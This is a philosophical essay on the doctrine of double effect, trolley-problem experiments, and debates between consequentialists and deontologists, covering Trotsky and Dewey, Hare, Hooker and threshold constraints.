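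If dropping a bomb is neutral in itself, both pilots meet the first condition. The tactical bomber also meets the second and third, because he doesn't aim at the deaths, and the loss of the factory, rather than the deaths, helps to win the war. He may attack if the victory is worth a hundred lives. The terror bomber fails the second and third conditions, because he intends the deaths and needs them to frighten the government. On the traditional view, he may not attack, however many lives an early surrender would save.

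Double effect does not excuse every unintended harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer, an American theorist of just war, added that soldiers must accept some extra risk to reduce the harm they foresee. The customary rules of war published by the Red Cross also require attackers to warn civilians where circumstances permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of this follows from the distinction between means and side effects, so the tactical bomber may satisfy Mangan's conditions and still act wrongly.

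Bentham could have accepted the fourth condition, since he also required the good to outweigh the evil. He would have asked why anyone should accept the second and third. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which gives a similar list, explains that producing the good effect through the bad one would mean using a bad means to a good end, "which is never allowed". Consequentialists dispute that claim, and the list alone gives them no reason to accept it.

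The principle gets better support from moral judgments that people make without relying on it. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, observes that it is virtually impossible to fight a modern war without harming innocent civilians. Terrorists harm them too, so anyone who condemns terrorism but isn't a pacifist needs to find a difference between terrorism and war. The traditional answer is that terrorists intend the harm.

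But the two pilots may not be a clean test of that answer. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, asks why the terror bomber sets out to kill children if he shares the other pilot's beliefs about what will win the war. He could presumably have attacked the factory instead. People who condemn him may be reacting to that needless choice rather than to his use of deaths as a means.

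### Does the terror bomber need anyone to die?

Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, raised a difficulty that defenders of double effect have been trying to solve ever since. The terror bomber only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the government surrenders. If they hid in deep shelters and came out unhurt after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. He can therefore say that he intends only the appearance of death and that the deaths are a side effect.

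Philippa Foot had already imagined a similar excuse, in a passage *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) quotes at length. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, with a party of potholers trapped behind him and the water rising. They use a stick of dynamite on him, and afterwards explain that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought nobody should accept this excuse, but she admitted it would be hard to say how close a harm must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended. Philosophers call this difficulty the closeness problem.

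McMahan shows that if bombing people is too close to killing them for the pilot to intend one without the other, then some people who kill in self-defence must also intend to kill. If a man can stop an attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at him at close range, followers of Aquinas want to say that he intends to stop the attacker and not to kill him. But burning a man at close range is about as close to killing him as bombing him is.

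The American philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoided measuring closeness by asking whether an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something to further his purpose through their involvement. He called this direct agency, and thought that it needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does equal harm. The terror bomber may not intend anyone's death, but he certainly intends his bombs to hit people, whereas the tactical bomber intends nothing for the civilians. Quinn's reason for caring about the difference, which was close to Kant's, was that someone who harms people through direct agency presumes that they are available for his purposes.

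Quinn's definition is still too broad. An official who summons a woman for jury duty involves her in his plans and restricts her liberty, but he does nothing objectionable. Quinn answered that his principle applies only to acts that would violate somebody's rights whatever the intention. McMahan replied with the case of a man who hopes to inherit his uncle's fortune. The man asks his uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike the uncle. The chance is one in a million, and the request would violate no right if the nephew only wanted a dry car. But the nephew's actual motive gives the uncle a serious complaint about the request.

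Quinn's definition also misses some cases. Fischer and colleagues imagine a terror bomber who aims at a school and hits a hospital by mistake. She planned nothing for the patients, and her plan for the children didn't hurt them, so Quinn has to count the killings as indirect.

McMahan fixed the definition by making it depend on what people intend and believe rather than on what happens. On his version, there is a special objection to an act if the agent intends an effect on someone and believes that the effect is bad for that person or will lead to serious harm or a high risk of it. This covers the bomber who hits the wrong building and Bennett's bomber, who knows that making people seem dead with high explosive will kill them. Consent, guilt or a duty can cancel the objection, which is why the official may summon the juror.

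McMahan's principle works well for the cases he considers, partly because he chose its clauses and exceptions to fit them. It can be no more reliable than the verdicts he started from, and he doesn't expect it to convince someone who rejects those. Joshua Stuchlik, who defends double effect in a recent book, thinks such repairs are unnecessary. He argues in the chapter *The Closeness Problem* (2021) that critics have exaggerated the difficulty and that double effect needs no test of closeness.

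### Whether a bad intention makes an act wrong

Other critics agree that the two pilots have different intentions but deny that this difference makes either raid wrong. Suppose both plan to bomb the same factory, which is next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the factory. The terror bomber wants to kill the children, and bombs the factory because that will cause the biggest explosion. The same children will die whichever pilot flies the raid.

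In *Self-Defense*, Thomson imagined a pilot asking whether he may drop the bombs and being told that it depends on what he would intend. "What a queer performance this would be!" she wrote. She thought he should consider the factory, the hospital and the war rather than his own intentions.

Scanlon agreed with her in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) and tried to explain why double effect nevertheless appeals to people. He thinks they confuse whether a person may do something, which depends on the reasons for and against it, with whether she decided well, which depends on the reasons she acted on. The terror bomber decides abominably, but if the factory is important enough, his act is permissible. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, quotes another of Scanlon's examples, in which a dying patient wants a drug that will kill him but is the only way to stop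 his pain. Whether the doctor may give it doesn't seem to depend on whether she means to end the pain by ending his life.

Thomson and Scanlon are not consequentialists, and their objection doesn't make terror bombing acceptable. In their example, destroying the factory justifies the raid. If there is no factory and the raid can do good only by killing civilians, a deontologist who believes in a right not to be used can condemn it without knowing the pilot's intentions.

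Defenders of double effect have several replies. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, points out that someone who is still deciding what she may do usually has no settled intention to examine. The terror bomber already has an intention, and he can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*.

McMahan also replies to Frances Kamm, who argued that the children have no right that the pilot act only for good reasons, since his reasons make no difference to what happens to them. In McMahan's counterexample, a man is about to be murdered, and a passer-by could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of her bones. Most people think she may let him die. She then realises that his organs could save several patients, but that the murderer might damage them. It still seems wrong for her to shoot the man in the head first to keep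 the organs intact, even though he will die at the same time anyway and the shooting makes no difference to him.

If that is right, how a person is involved in a death can matter even when the victim is no worse off. Deontologists who think killing is worse than letting die can't dismiss intention just because the victim dies either way, since that argument would also count against their own distinction. The example only undermines this one argument and doesn't show that intention matters. Consequentialists can ignore it, because they give no weight in itself to intention or to the difference between killing and letting die.

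Lillehammer gives an example in which the purpose does seem to make the act wrong. A man truthfully tells a woman's friends about her failure in a talent competition, just to humiliate her. Anyone who understands what he is doing can see what is wrong with it. The example is convincing about humiliation, which consists partly in the purpose, but it is less clear that it helps with bombs, which kill people whatever the pilot intends.

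Stuchlik introduces his defence of double effect in *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2022) with Anscombe's protest against an Oxford honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had authorised the bombing of Hiroshima. He explains why intention should matter by appealing to solidarity, a standard for how we should treat others as fellow human beings. Someone who harms another person intentionally falls short of solidarity because he shows a desire that the harm come about, whereas someone who causes harm as a side effect falls short only if he is reckless. In the chapter *The Irrelevance Theory and More Objections* (2021), Stuchlik answers the complaint that double effect makes people attend to their own minds when they should attend to the world.

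Solidarity is a more attractive basis for double effect than concern for one's own innocence. A consequentialist will say that solidarity also requires concern for the people whom an early surrender would save. Bennett's bomber is a problem for Stuchlik too, because the bomber would be content for the civilians to survive in their shelters. Stuchlik could reply that the bomber still wants to drop bombs on them, which is a hostile wish, but then the objection is to what the bomber is prepared to do to them for his purposes, which is close to Quinn's view.

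### Side effects and the invasion of Iraq

Governments also claim good side effects for their wars. In 2003 Britain and Australia said they were using force against Iraq to enforce United Nations resolutions and remove its supposed weapons of mass destruction. When nobody found the weapons, supporters of the war spoke more often of the benefits to Iraqis of removing Saddam Hussein. The legal scholars Robert Cryer and Andrew Simester objected that a side effect cannot justify the means, even though an end may sometimes do so.

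Enoch (2006), in *Ends, Means, Side-Effects, and Beyond*, disagreed. He assumed for the sake of argument that the Iraq war did Iraqis more good than harm, though he said he didn't know whether it did. Like Thomson, he separated whether an act is permissible from whether the agent is to blame. A man who diverts a trolley from five people towards one because he hates the one acts permissibly, but for a vile reason. Similarly, humanitarian reasons might have made the invasion permissible even if Britain acted for other reasons, though Britain might still deserve blame.

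Enoch also argued, following Kamm, that something can move a person to act without being an end, a means or a side effect. He buys a car to drive to work and take his daughter to kindergarten. Its low price is neither his end nor a means to it, but he wouldn't have bought the car without it. Kamm calls this a condition of action. Enoch's moral example is Dave, who hates Bob and would like to kill him but would never commit murder. Bob is about to make a serious and unjustified attack on Andy. Dave doesn't care about Andy, but he sees that killing Bob is now permissible, and kills him. Dave is not a hero, but he is less to blame than a man who would have killed Bob even if it were impermissible.

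Tony Blair told his party in February 2003 that the moral case for removing Saddam "is not the reason we act" but is why Britain could act with a clear conscience. Enoch thinks Blair may have been describing a condition of this kind. If Blair was sincere, and would not have gone to war without the expected benefits to Iraqis, he wasn't being hypocritical when he mentioned them later. The distinction is useful but easy to abuse, because a government can always say afterwards that it would not have acted without whatever good came of the war.

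Enoch doubted whether double effect applies to states. A state's intentions are an artificial product of many people's motives, institutional rules and political bargains, so it is hard to see why they should determine what it may do. A private person may perhaps refuse to do wrong herself whatever the consequences, but a minister's job is to take all the foreseeable consequences into account. These are good reasons not to ask what a state's motives were, but they count for less against a version of double effect based on plans. An order to keep destroying a residential district until the government gives in requires civilians to suffer, whatever the ministers who signed it felt.

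### How people judge the trolley cases

Much of the support for double effect comes from ordinary moral judgments, so it matters how people reach them. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Suppose a man diverts a trolley towards a worker to save a rare wildflower. Many people may feel that he intended the worker's death, though they wouldn't say this of someone who did the same thing to save five lives. If so, they may be classing a harm as a means because they already think the act is wrong. It would then be circular to argue that the act is wrong because the harm was a means.

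Experiments can reduce the problem by describing exactly how the victim dies. Awad and colleagues (2020) put three trolley cases to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In the first, a bystander can divert the trolley away from five workers and towards one. In the second, Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because the one worker's body stops it. In the third, someone must push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent accepted the sacrifice in the first case, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country, although the shares varied a good deal. The participants were visitors to a website, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

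These figures give double effect only modest support. Approval was only nine points lower in Loop, where the worker is a means, than in the ordinary side-track case, where the worker is not. It fell by another 21 points on the footbridge, where the victim is also a means, so some other difference between the cases must explain that further drop.

People seem to object partly to the push itself. The psychologist Joshua Greene reports in *Moral Tribes* (2013) that 31 per cent of his participants approved of pushing the man by hand, while 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. In both cases his body stops the trolley. But when someone running to reach a switch would knock a man off the footbridge as a side effect, 81 per cent approved, even though she used the force of her own body. People seem to object most when a killer both uses personal force and uses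 the victim as a means.

Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They found that personal force made sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. They also found the combined effect of force and intention in the Western group, but the evidence in the other two groups was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded.

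Professional philosophers are divided along similar lines. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 63 per cent favoured diverting the trolley and 13 per cent opposed it, while 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. The rest were undecided or gave other answers. The survey shows that the verdict against pushing is not just a beginner's mistake, but philosophers learned ethics from these same examples, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the verdict is true. Thomson, who had made the trolley cases famous, later changed her mind and argued that a bystander may not divert the trolley either.

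### Greene's argument and Berker's reply

Greene thinks the experiments give us reason to distrust deontological intuitions. In brain-scanning studies from 2001 onwards, he and his colleagues found that dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. He concluded that the objection to pushing comes from a quick emotional reaction, while the judgment that five lives outweigh one comes from slower reasoning. He argues that the emotional reaction is a response to personal force, which is morally irrelevant. If a friend called from the footbridge to ask whether he should kill the man, we wouldn't say it depended on whether he would use his hands or a switch. Greene infers that we should rely less on the emotional reaction and more on weighing harms and benefits.

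Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that brain scans add almost nothing to Greene's argument. At most, they can show which features of a case people respond to. To conclude that people respond to the wrong features, Greene needs the premise that personal force doesn't matter morally, and he gets that premise from a moral intuition. He also can't dismiss the intuition against pushing just because it is emotional, since an emotion may alert people to something that matters.

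Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but he thinks it can be one nobody would dispute. If researchers found that juries punished black defendants more severely for the same crimes, we would need the premise that race is irrelevant to guilt to conclude that the verdicts were unreliable, but we would still have learned something from the research. That is a fair answer to Berker. Hardly any deontologist thinks killing with one's hands is worse in itself than killing with a switch, so Greene can use that premise without begging the question against them. A deontologist who relied on the difference between the footbridge case and the ordinary trolley case should accept that part of it comes from the push.

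The research does not support Greene in the same way on the rest of the difference. In Awad's study, people were a little less willing to sacrifice the worker in Loop than in Switch, though nobody is pushed in Loop. The worker's body is still the means of saving the five, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters. Greene assumes that only the number of deaths counts if he calls it irrelevant, while a deontologist who calls it relevant because people respond to it assumes that they are responding to something real. Showing that this response has a cause in the brain would not be enough to discredit it, since the belief that five deaths are worse than one also has such a cause and nobody thinks that this alone discredits that belief.

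Psychology can therefore discredit particular pieces of evidence when both sides agree that the feature behind them is irrelevant. It has weakened the footbridge case as an argument for deontology. It has weakened the case of the woman and the five murderers much less, because that case doesn't depend on how she kills the sixth stranger. Most deontologists would tell her not to do it even if she could use a switch.

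## Why a consequentialist may refuse bad means

The woman who faces five murderers can be certain that killing the sixth stranger will save the five and have no other effects. Real people never know this much. A consequentialist can therefore tell her to kill and still advise everyone else to treat killing, theft and lying as almost out of the question. McNaughton and Rawling call this the conformist strategy in their 2007 chapter *Deontology*. A defiant consequentialist instead says that common moral rules are mistaken wherever they conflict with doing the most good.

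### The standard and the method

Conformists separate the criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right or wrong, from the decision procedure, the method a person uses to choose. For a consequentialist, the criterion is how good the outcome is, but it doesn't follow that people should choose by calculating outcomes. Cummiskey compares this to tennis in his article on consequentialism for the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). A player wants to win, but she plays best when she is absorbed in the game and relies on practised habits instead of working out how each stroke will affect the result.

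The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* lists four reasons why calculating the consequences of each act would work badly as a general method. People often don't know what their acts will lead to. Finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. Even when people have the facts, they make mistakes, especially if they are in a hurry or stand to gain. And if everyone knew that their neighbours would lie or steal whenever it seemed to do the most good, they could hardly trust one another. Some philosophers, including Peter Singer and David Lewis, have denied that trust would break down, but the other three reasons are enough to persuade nearly all consequentialists. Even Moore, who defined a duty as the act that does the most good, warned more strongly than most against departing from generally useful rules.

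The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare worked this out most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which describes two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they have absorbed, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they ask which principles it would be best for people to absorb, and what to do when two principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could do all his thinking at the critical level. Human beings need both levels, and their critical thinking is least reliable in an emergency. A police chief facing a riot should therefore find it unthinkable to frame an innocent man. If he does start to consider it, he should first suspect a mistake in his own reasoning rather than in the rule.

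### A theft that looks worthwhile

Suppose the head of a relief agency wants to steal medicine from a hospital and send it by convoy to a besieged town. Thirty of the hospital's patients will die without it. She thinks the convoy has an 80 per cent chance of getting through, in which case it will save 100 people. The expected value of a plan is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. By her figures, the theft will save 80 people on average and kill 30, for an expected net gain of 50 lives.

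She then checks her record and finds that, of the many earlier convoys she gave an 80 per cent chance of arriving, only 40 per cent did. If this one is no different, the theft will save 40 lives on average, and the expected gain falls to 10 lives. She also left out how other hospitals will react when they hear about the theft. If they stop sharing supplies with relief agencies and another 20 people die as a result, she should expect the theft to kill ten more people than it saves. With only one of these corrections, she would still have expected it to save more people than it kills.

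People are overconfident about harmless plans too, but the error matters more when the plan does harm. If she had bought the medicine and the convoy had failed, she would have wasted money. With the theft, the thirty deaths are certain and only the benefit depends on her estimate. Bentham's conditions might have stopped her sooner, since she never asked the hospital what it could spare.

The corrections won't always make honesty the better choice. If the medicine could save 200 people instead of 100, the theft would save 80 lives on average even at the lower chance of success, and lead to 50 deaths. A consequentialist would then have to recommend the theft or explain why the agency's head should ignore this calculation.

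### Trotsky and Dewey

In 1938, Leon Trotsky and the American philosopher John Dewey agreed that only ends justify means, but disagreed about how carefully anyone has to weigh the consequences. Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution, was living in exile in Mexico. Stalin's prosecutors had accused him of serious crimes at the Moscow trials, and Dewey had travelled to Mexico in 1937 to chair an inquiry into the charges. Public Seminar's *John Dewey's Encounter with Leon Trotsky* (2014) recounts that the inquiry found Trotsky not guilty and called the trials frame-ups, although Dewey had no sympathy with his politics.

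The Marxist magazine New International printed Trotsky's *Their Morals and Ours* in June 1938. He argued that a means can be justified only by its end, and that the end needs a justification too. His own end was to increase human power over nature and abolish the power of people over one another. He denied that this made everything permissible. Revolutionaries must not deceive the workers or set some of them against others, he argued, because nobody could liberate the workers that way. He also rejected the assassination of individual officials, except in a civil war, because he thought theory and experience showed it didn't work. But he took full responsibility for a 1919 decree that allowed the Bolsheviks to hold the relatives of disloyal commanders as hostages. He claimed, without giving evidence for the figure, that the revolution would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives if it had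 been less generous from the beginning.

The magazine invited Dewey to reply. In *On Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) accepted that only consequences can justify any means. He then pointed out that "end" can refer either to the end-in-view, which is the result a person has in mind, or to the result he actually gets. A man building a house is guided by his idea of it, which may differ a good deal from the house he finishes. Dewey thought the saying that the end justifies the means had a bad name because people let the end-in-view justify their means and never examine what those means will bring about.

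Dewey thought Trotsky had made this mistake. Trotsky called the class struggle the "law of all laws" and said that revolutionary morality deduces its rules of conduct from it. Dewey compared this to a doctor who deduces the only possible route to health from a law of biology and sees no need to examine anything further. Even if class struggle were a law of history, it wouldn't necessarily lead to the liberation of mankind. People can also wage it in many ways, and they can choose well among these only by looking at the results of each. Dewey suggested that the Soviet Union had turned out as it did partly because its rulers had not done this.

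Trotsky never answered, but the American Marxist George Novack did so for him in *Liberal Morality* (1965), arguing that the laws of class struggle are generalisations from centuries of evidence. A trade union doesn't need an experiment to know that an employer will resist a pay rise, just as a lathe operator doesn't need one to know that a soft bit won't cut hard steel. This is a good reply to the complaint about deduction, since everybody reasons from what they have already learned, but it is a poor defence of revolution. Unions have bargained over pay thousands of times and soon found out what worked, whereas nobody had ever reached a society without oppression by Trotsky's route, so he had no successes to generalise from.

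Dewey was a little unfair to Trotsky, who did appeal to experience when he rejected assassination. But Dewey was right about the hostages, because there Trotsky guessed about the lives saved instead of examining the question. If a careful inquiry had shown that seizing hostages would shorten the civil war and save lives overall, Dewey would have had no further objection in principle. A deontologist would still object, and neither man gave her a reason not to. Trotsky treated belief in eternal moral truths as the only alternative to his view, and Dewey rejected such truths without arguing against them.

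### Distrusting one's own reasoning

Dewey wanted people to examine consequences without prejudice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, doubted in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that they can do so when power is at stake. He suggested that some of our ancestors left more descendants because they seized power for themselves while sincerely believing they did it for the tribe. If we have inherited this tendency, a plan to take power will seem noble to the person who stands to gain from it, and that impression is weak evidence that the plan will help anyone else. He compared the human mind to a computer with corrupted hardware.

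Yudkowsky's remedy is that people should refuse, for the tribe's sake, to cheat or murder their way to power even when the tribe would benefit. Though this sounds paradoxical, it makes sense in the same way as handing over your car keys before a party because you know that you will feel perfectly fit to drive after drinking. He called the ban on bad means "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". He added that creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerated the harm they did to others whenever they helped themselves, would need the opposite rule. Without it, he argued, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

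Yudkowsky also replied to philosophers who ask whether to kill one person to save five. A human, he said, can answer that she could never be as certain as the example requires, and so refuse to apply its conclusion to herself. He admitted that this seemed like a dodge, and accepted that killing the one would be right in a society of artificial minds with accurate estimates and no tendency to be corrupted by power. He thought a well-designed AI would lack that tendency, because evolution had built it into humans for a particular purpose. That may be true of a program written from scratch, but a system that learns from human writing could also pick up human biases.

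The argument from evolution is more convincing about coups than about killing in general. An officer who plans to save his country by ruling it has an obvious motive to deceive himself. The woman who could stop five murders by killing a stranger gains nothing from it, so on Yudkowsky's account she has less reason to distrust her judgment. She may still be overconfident, as most people are, but to judge that she needs a record of her past estimates rather than an argument about evolution.

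### Whether the theory is too easy to abuse

Critics use this same tendency to self-deception against consequentialism, arguing that a theory on which good enough results justify anything gives people a dangerous excuse. Chappell (2023) replies in *The Abusability Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, that such excuses have usually proved disastrously false. A utilitarian therefore has strong reason to be suspicious when anyone proposes to violate people's rights for the greater good.

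Chappell distinguishes two ways a utilitarian can take a rule seriously. She can treat it as a rule of thumb, which she may set aside when she has more reliable information. Or she can adopt it as a policy without exceptions, because every other policy open to her, including judging each case by expected value, would turn out worse. His example is an official who believes that only torture will reveal where a nuclear bomb is hidden. Chappell allows that torture could be justified if millions of lives really depended on it, but he would still want the courts to punish the torturer. An official who would torture a suspect to save millions, but wouldn't go to prison to save them, probably doesn't believe that their lives depend on the torture.

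This is a sensible way to discourage false claims of emergency without requiring anyone to decide in advance that torture is always wrong. But it moves the difficulty to the judge, because once the bomb is safe and the facts are clear, imprisoning the official who saved millions may do little good in itself. The judge must punish him for the sake of the policy, and she must believe that pardoning even one genuine rescuer would encourage enough false claims to make the pardon a mistake.

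Chappell admits that clumsy people might still do great harm in trying to follow utilitarianism, and that dishonest people might use it as cover. He answers that people can misuse true claims, so neither danger shows that the theory is false. He adds that critics may add to the danger themselves, because if they keep telling utilitarians that their theory justifies atrocities, some may believe them. Both points are fair, but deontologists can use the first one equally well. Even if strict rules have made people cruel or stubborn, that doesn't show that the rules are mistaken.

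### Hooker's code and rule worship

Hare and Chappell use rules to decide what to do, but they judge the act itself by its outcome. Brad Hooker, the consequentialist who accused Anscombe of begging the question, judges the act by the rules. On his theory, rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation accepted it.

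Hooker's definition assumes that an overwhelming majority accepts the code, rather than everybody, because a society in which everyone kept the rules would need no rules about punishment. He considers new generations so that the difficulty of talking people out of sexist beliefs can't count in favour of a sexist code. He also counts the burden of teaching a code. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. But teaching it would take away 7 units, and teaching the simple code only 1, so the simple code is better by 1 unit overall. For the same reason, the best code will probably contain plain rules against killing, stealing and lying, rather than a rule that permits them whenever they would do the most good.

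The head of the relief agency may therefore have to leave the medicine alone even when taking it would save 200 people, though Hooker allows exceptions to prevent disasters. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, had attacked theories of this kind in 1956. Smart thought a person is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship" if she obeys a rule when she knows that breaking it will have better results, because she adopted the rule for the good it does and is now keeping it when it does harm.

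Smart's charge is much weaker against someone who can't tell real exceptions to a rule from mistaken ones. If most of the exceptions people think they have found are mistakes, that person will do better to ignore them all, and doing so isn't superstitious. But Hooker says breaking the rule is wrong even when the exception is real. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes a critic, Wiland, who finds it "rather arbitrary" to choose rules for the good they produce and then refuse to judge acts the same way. A rule consequentialist could add an exception for every case in which breaking the rule does more good, but then her code would require the same acts as Smart's theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists this collapse as a separate objection. Hooker can answer it by pointing out that a code with so many exceptions would be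 hard to teach, and that nobody could trust people who had learned it. Hooker returns to these objections in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (2026).

A rule consequentialist can escape the charge of incoherence by denying that he began with the aim of producing the most good. Hooker starts instead from rules that most people already find convincing, and argues that rule consequentialism explains them better than any rival does. This also avoids a second objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who defends the theory by assuming that we should judge everything by its consequences is begging the question about which kind of moral theory is best. Hooker's argument doesn't do this, because a deontologist such as Ross accepts the same rules. But Hooker is then no longer defending the claim that only an act's results can justify it. He thinks that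 a theft with the best results can be wrong, and he disagrees with Ross about whether a more basic principle explains why.

### A theory that advises against itself

If people do the most good when they don't think like consequentialists, perhaps they should stop believing in consequentialism. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should not believe it. The English philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that utilitarianism's fate is "to usher itself from the scene". Cummiskey imagines a gas that would turn everyone into a deontologist and lead them to do more good. Consequentialists apparently ought to release it. Some deontologists say that a self-effacing theory fails because a moral theory is supposed to guide action.

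Cummiskey replies that this begs the question against consequentialists, who distinguish what makes a theory true from what makes it useful to believe. But some consequentialists think a moral code must be fit for everyone to know, so people can have a reason to accept the critics' premise without first rejecting consequentialism. A better reply is that the theory does guide the people who release the gas. They achieve exactly what they wanted, so the theory hasn't defeated itself by its own standard. Chappell adds that anyone who isn't an absolutist faces similar cases. If a demon would torture everybody forever unless you let him brainwash you into false moral beliefs, you should let him, whichever theory is true.

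The problem is harder to dismiss in more ordinary cases. Suppose a man follows the best rules and keeps a promise, but breaking it would have done more good. By the act consequentialist's criterion he acted wrongly, even though he chose as consequentialists advise. They can say that he did the wrong thing but deserves no blame for it. This is consistent, but it means that calling the act "wrong" has very little practical use, since he shouldn't have tried to avoid it and nobody should reproach him for it.

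A few consequentialists might keep the theory to themselves and teach everyone else to believe in rights. Critics call this "government house utilitarianism" because it resembles colonial rule. Chappell prefers to explain openly why rules matter, and he has a good practical reason to, since people who think they are clever enough to keep the secret are also likely to think they can judge when to break the rules.

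### The wrong reason for not killing

Suppose the head of the agency decides against the theft, and explains that her forecasts have been poor and that other hospitals would stop trusting her. A deontologist will agree with her decision but find her explanation incomplete, because the thirty patients would have had a complaint against her for the theft even if her forecasts had been perfect. She did count their deaths, but only as a harm that enough rescues could outweigh.

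McNaughton and Rawling make this complaint about friendship. On Hooker's theory, John shouldn't let Mary down because people feel more secure in a society that teaches loyalty. They think his reason should be that she is his friend. They also say that the conformist's ideal person is mistaken about what makes acts right, since she believes in duties to her friends that, on the theory, don't exist. They don't make the same complaint about killing. They defended constraints in 1998, but by 2007 they had tentatively given them up because they could find no account that removed the constraints' "air of irrationality". A deontologist who still believes in constraints can extend the complaint to killing. She will say that the sixth stranger's objection to being killed is not that a code permitting it would have worse effects.

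Cummiskey would answer that a consequentialist at least offers some basis for the rule, where the deontologist has only "it just seems right to me". The deontologist can reply that most of us, before adopting any theory, would be alarmed by a colleague who said he had considered killing us for our organs and decided against it because his predictions are often wrong. But Hare could explain the alarm too, since a man with well-trained intuitions would never have considered killing us. Both theories therefore predict the alarm, so it doesn't settle which is true. For the same reason, Hare can't discredit the conviction that killing is wrong in itself just by showing that the conviction is useful.

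The conformist strategy does not answer the charge that consequentialists beg the question, because it still assumes that only the outcome matters. Hare relies on that premise when he chooses which principles people should absorb, and his archangel, who makes no mistakes, would kill the sixth stranger. But the strategy greatly reduces how often the two sides disagree in practice. Both can tell a police officer not to lie in court and a revolutionary who has never examined his results to leave the hostages alone. They still disagree when the expected gain is large even after every correction for bias and lost trust. The conformist must then either recommend the bad means or keep to a rule that Smart would call superstitious.

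## Whether constraints give way when enough is at stake

Consequentialists who tell people to follow strict rules run into trouble when breaking a rule would do enormous good, and so do deontologists. Deontologists can say fairly comfortably that the woman may not kill one stranger to prevent five murders. But suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless somebody tortures an innocent man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people think forbidding the torture reduces a theory to absurdity.

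### Absolute and threshold constraints

Absolutists accept that result. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and Aquinas and Anscombe thought nothing could justify intentionally killing the innocent. Most absolutists hold that only a few acts are always wrong, such as murder, rape and perhaps torture, and decide other questions partly by consequences.

Threshold deontologists hold that a constraint binds only until obeying it would allow a large enough harm. Johnson (2020), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, illustrates the view's appeal with two cases. Leona may not kill a healthy person to save five dying patients, but it is hard to believe that Janik does wrong if he kills one bystander to save millions. The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds such a view. As Alexander (2000) describes it in *Deontology at the Threshold*, the good at stake counts for more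 if it prevents something horrible than if it only makes people better off.

In the simplest version, one fixed level of disaster suspends every constraint. In a sliding-scale version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so a person may lie to prevent a much smaller harm than would justify torture.

Absolutists reply that their critics are absolutists too. A utilitarian allows no exceptions to the principle that we should produce the most happiness, and most people are more confident that torture is wrong than they are of that principle. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to exceptionless rules as such, but it does little to make the million deaths easier to accept. Someone can think the interrogator should save the million people without holding any moral theory, so the example doesn't beg the question against absolutists, any more than Transplant begs it against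 consequentialists.

### Why a thousand lives and not 999?

Anyone who believes in thresholds faces the question of where they are. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder somebody else. A threshold deontologist says you must refuse if they have one hostage, but may commit the murder if they have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board. The murder must therefore become permissible somewhere between 1 and 400. Suppose the number is 57. Murdering someone to save 56 people is then wrong, but one more hostage makes it right. The 57th hostage's life is worth no more than anybody else's, so the threshold looks arbitrary, and surely the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

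She might answer that 57 deaths are far worse than two, which is true, but they are only slightly worse than 56. She might also say that a wise person would judge each case on its merits. Ellis calls this "bluff and rhetoric" unless something about the cases gives that person a basis for judging.

A more popular reply is that the threshold is vague. No single hair separates a bald man from one who isn't bald, yet some men are plainly bald. Likewise, murder to save one hostage may be plainly wrong and murder to save 400 plainly right, with no sharp boundary between them. Ellis grants that there may be no sharp boundary, but asks why the blurred region should lie between 50 and 60 rather than between 7 and 20. People's agreement about colours settles where red shades into orange, but agreement can't settle a moral question, because a person must be able to judge that her whole society is mistaken.

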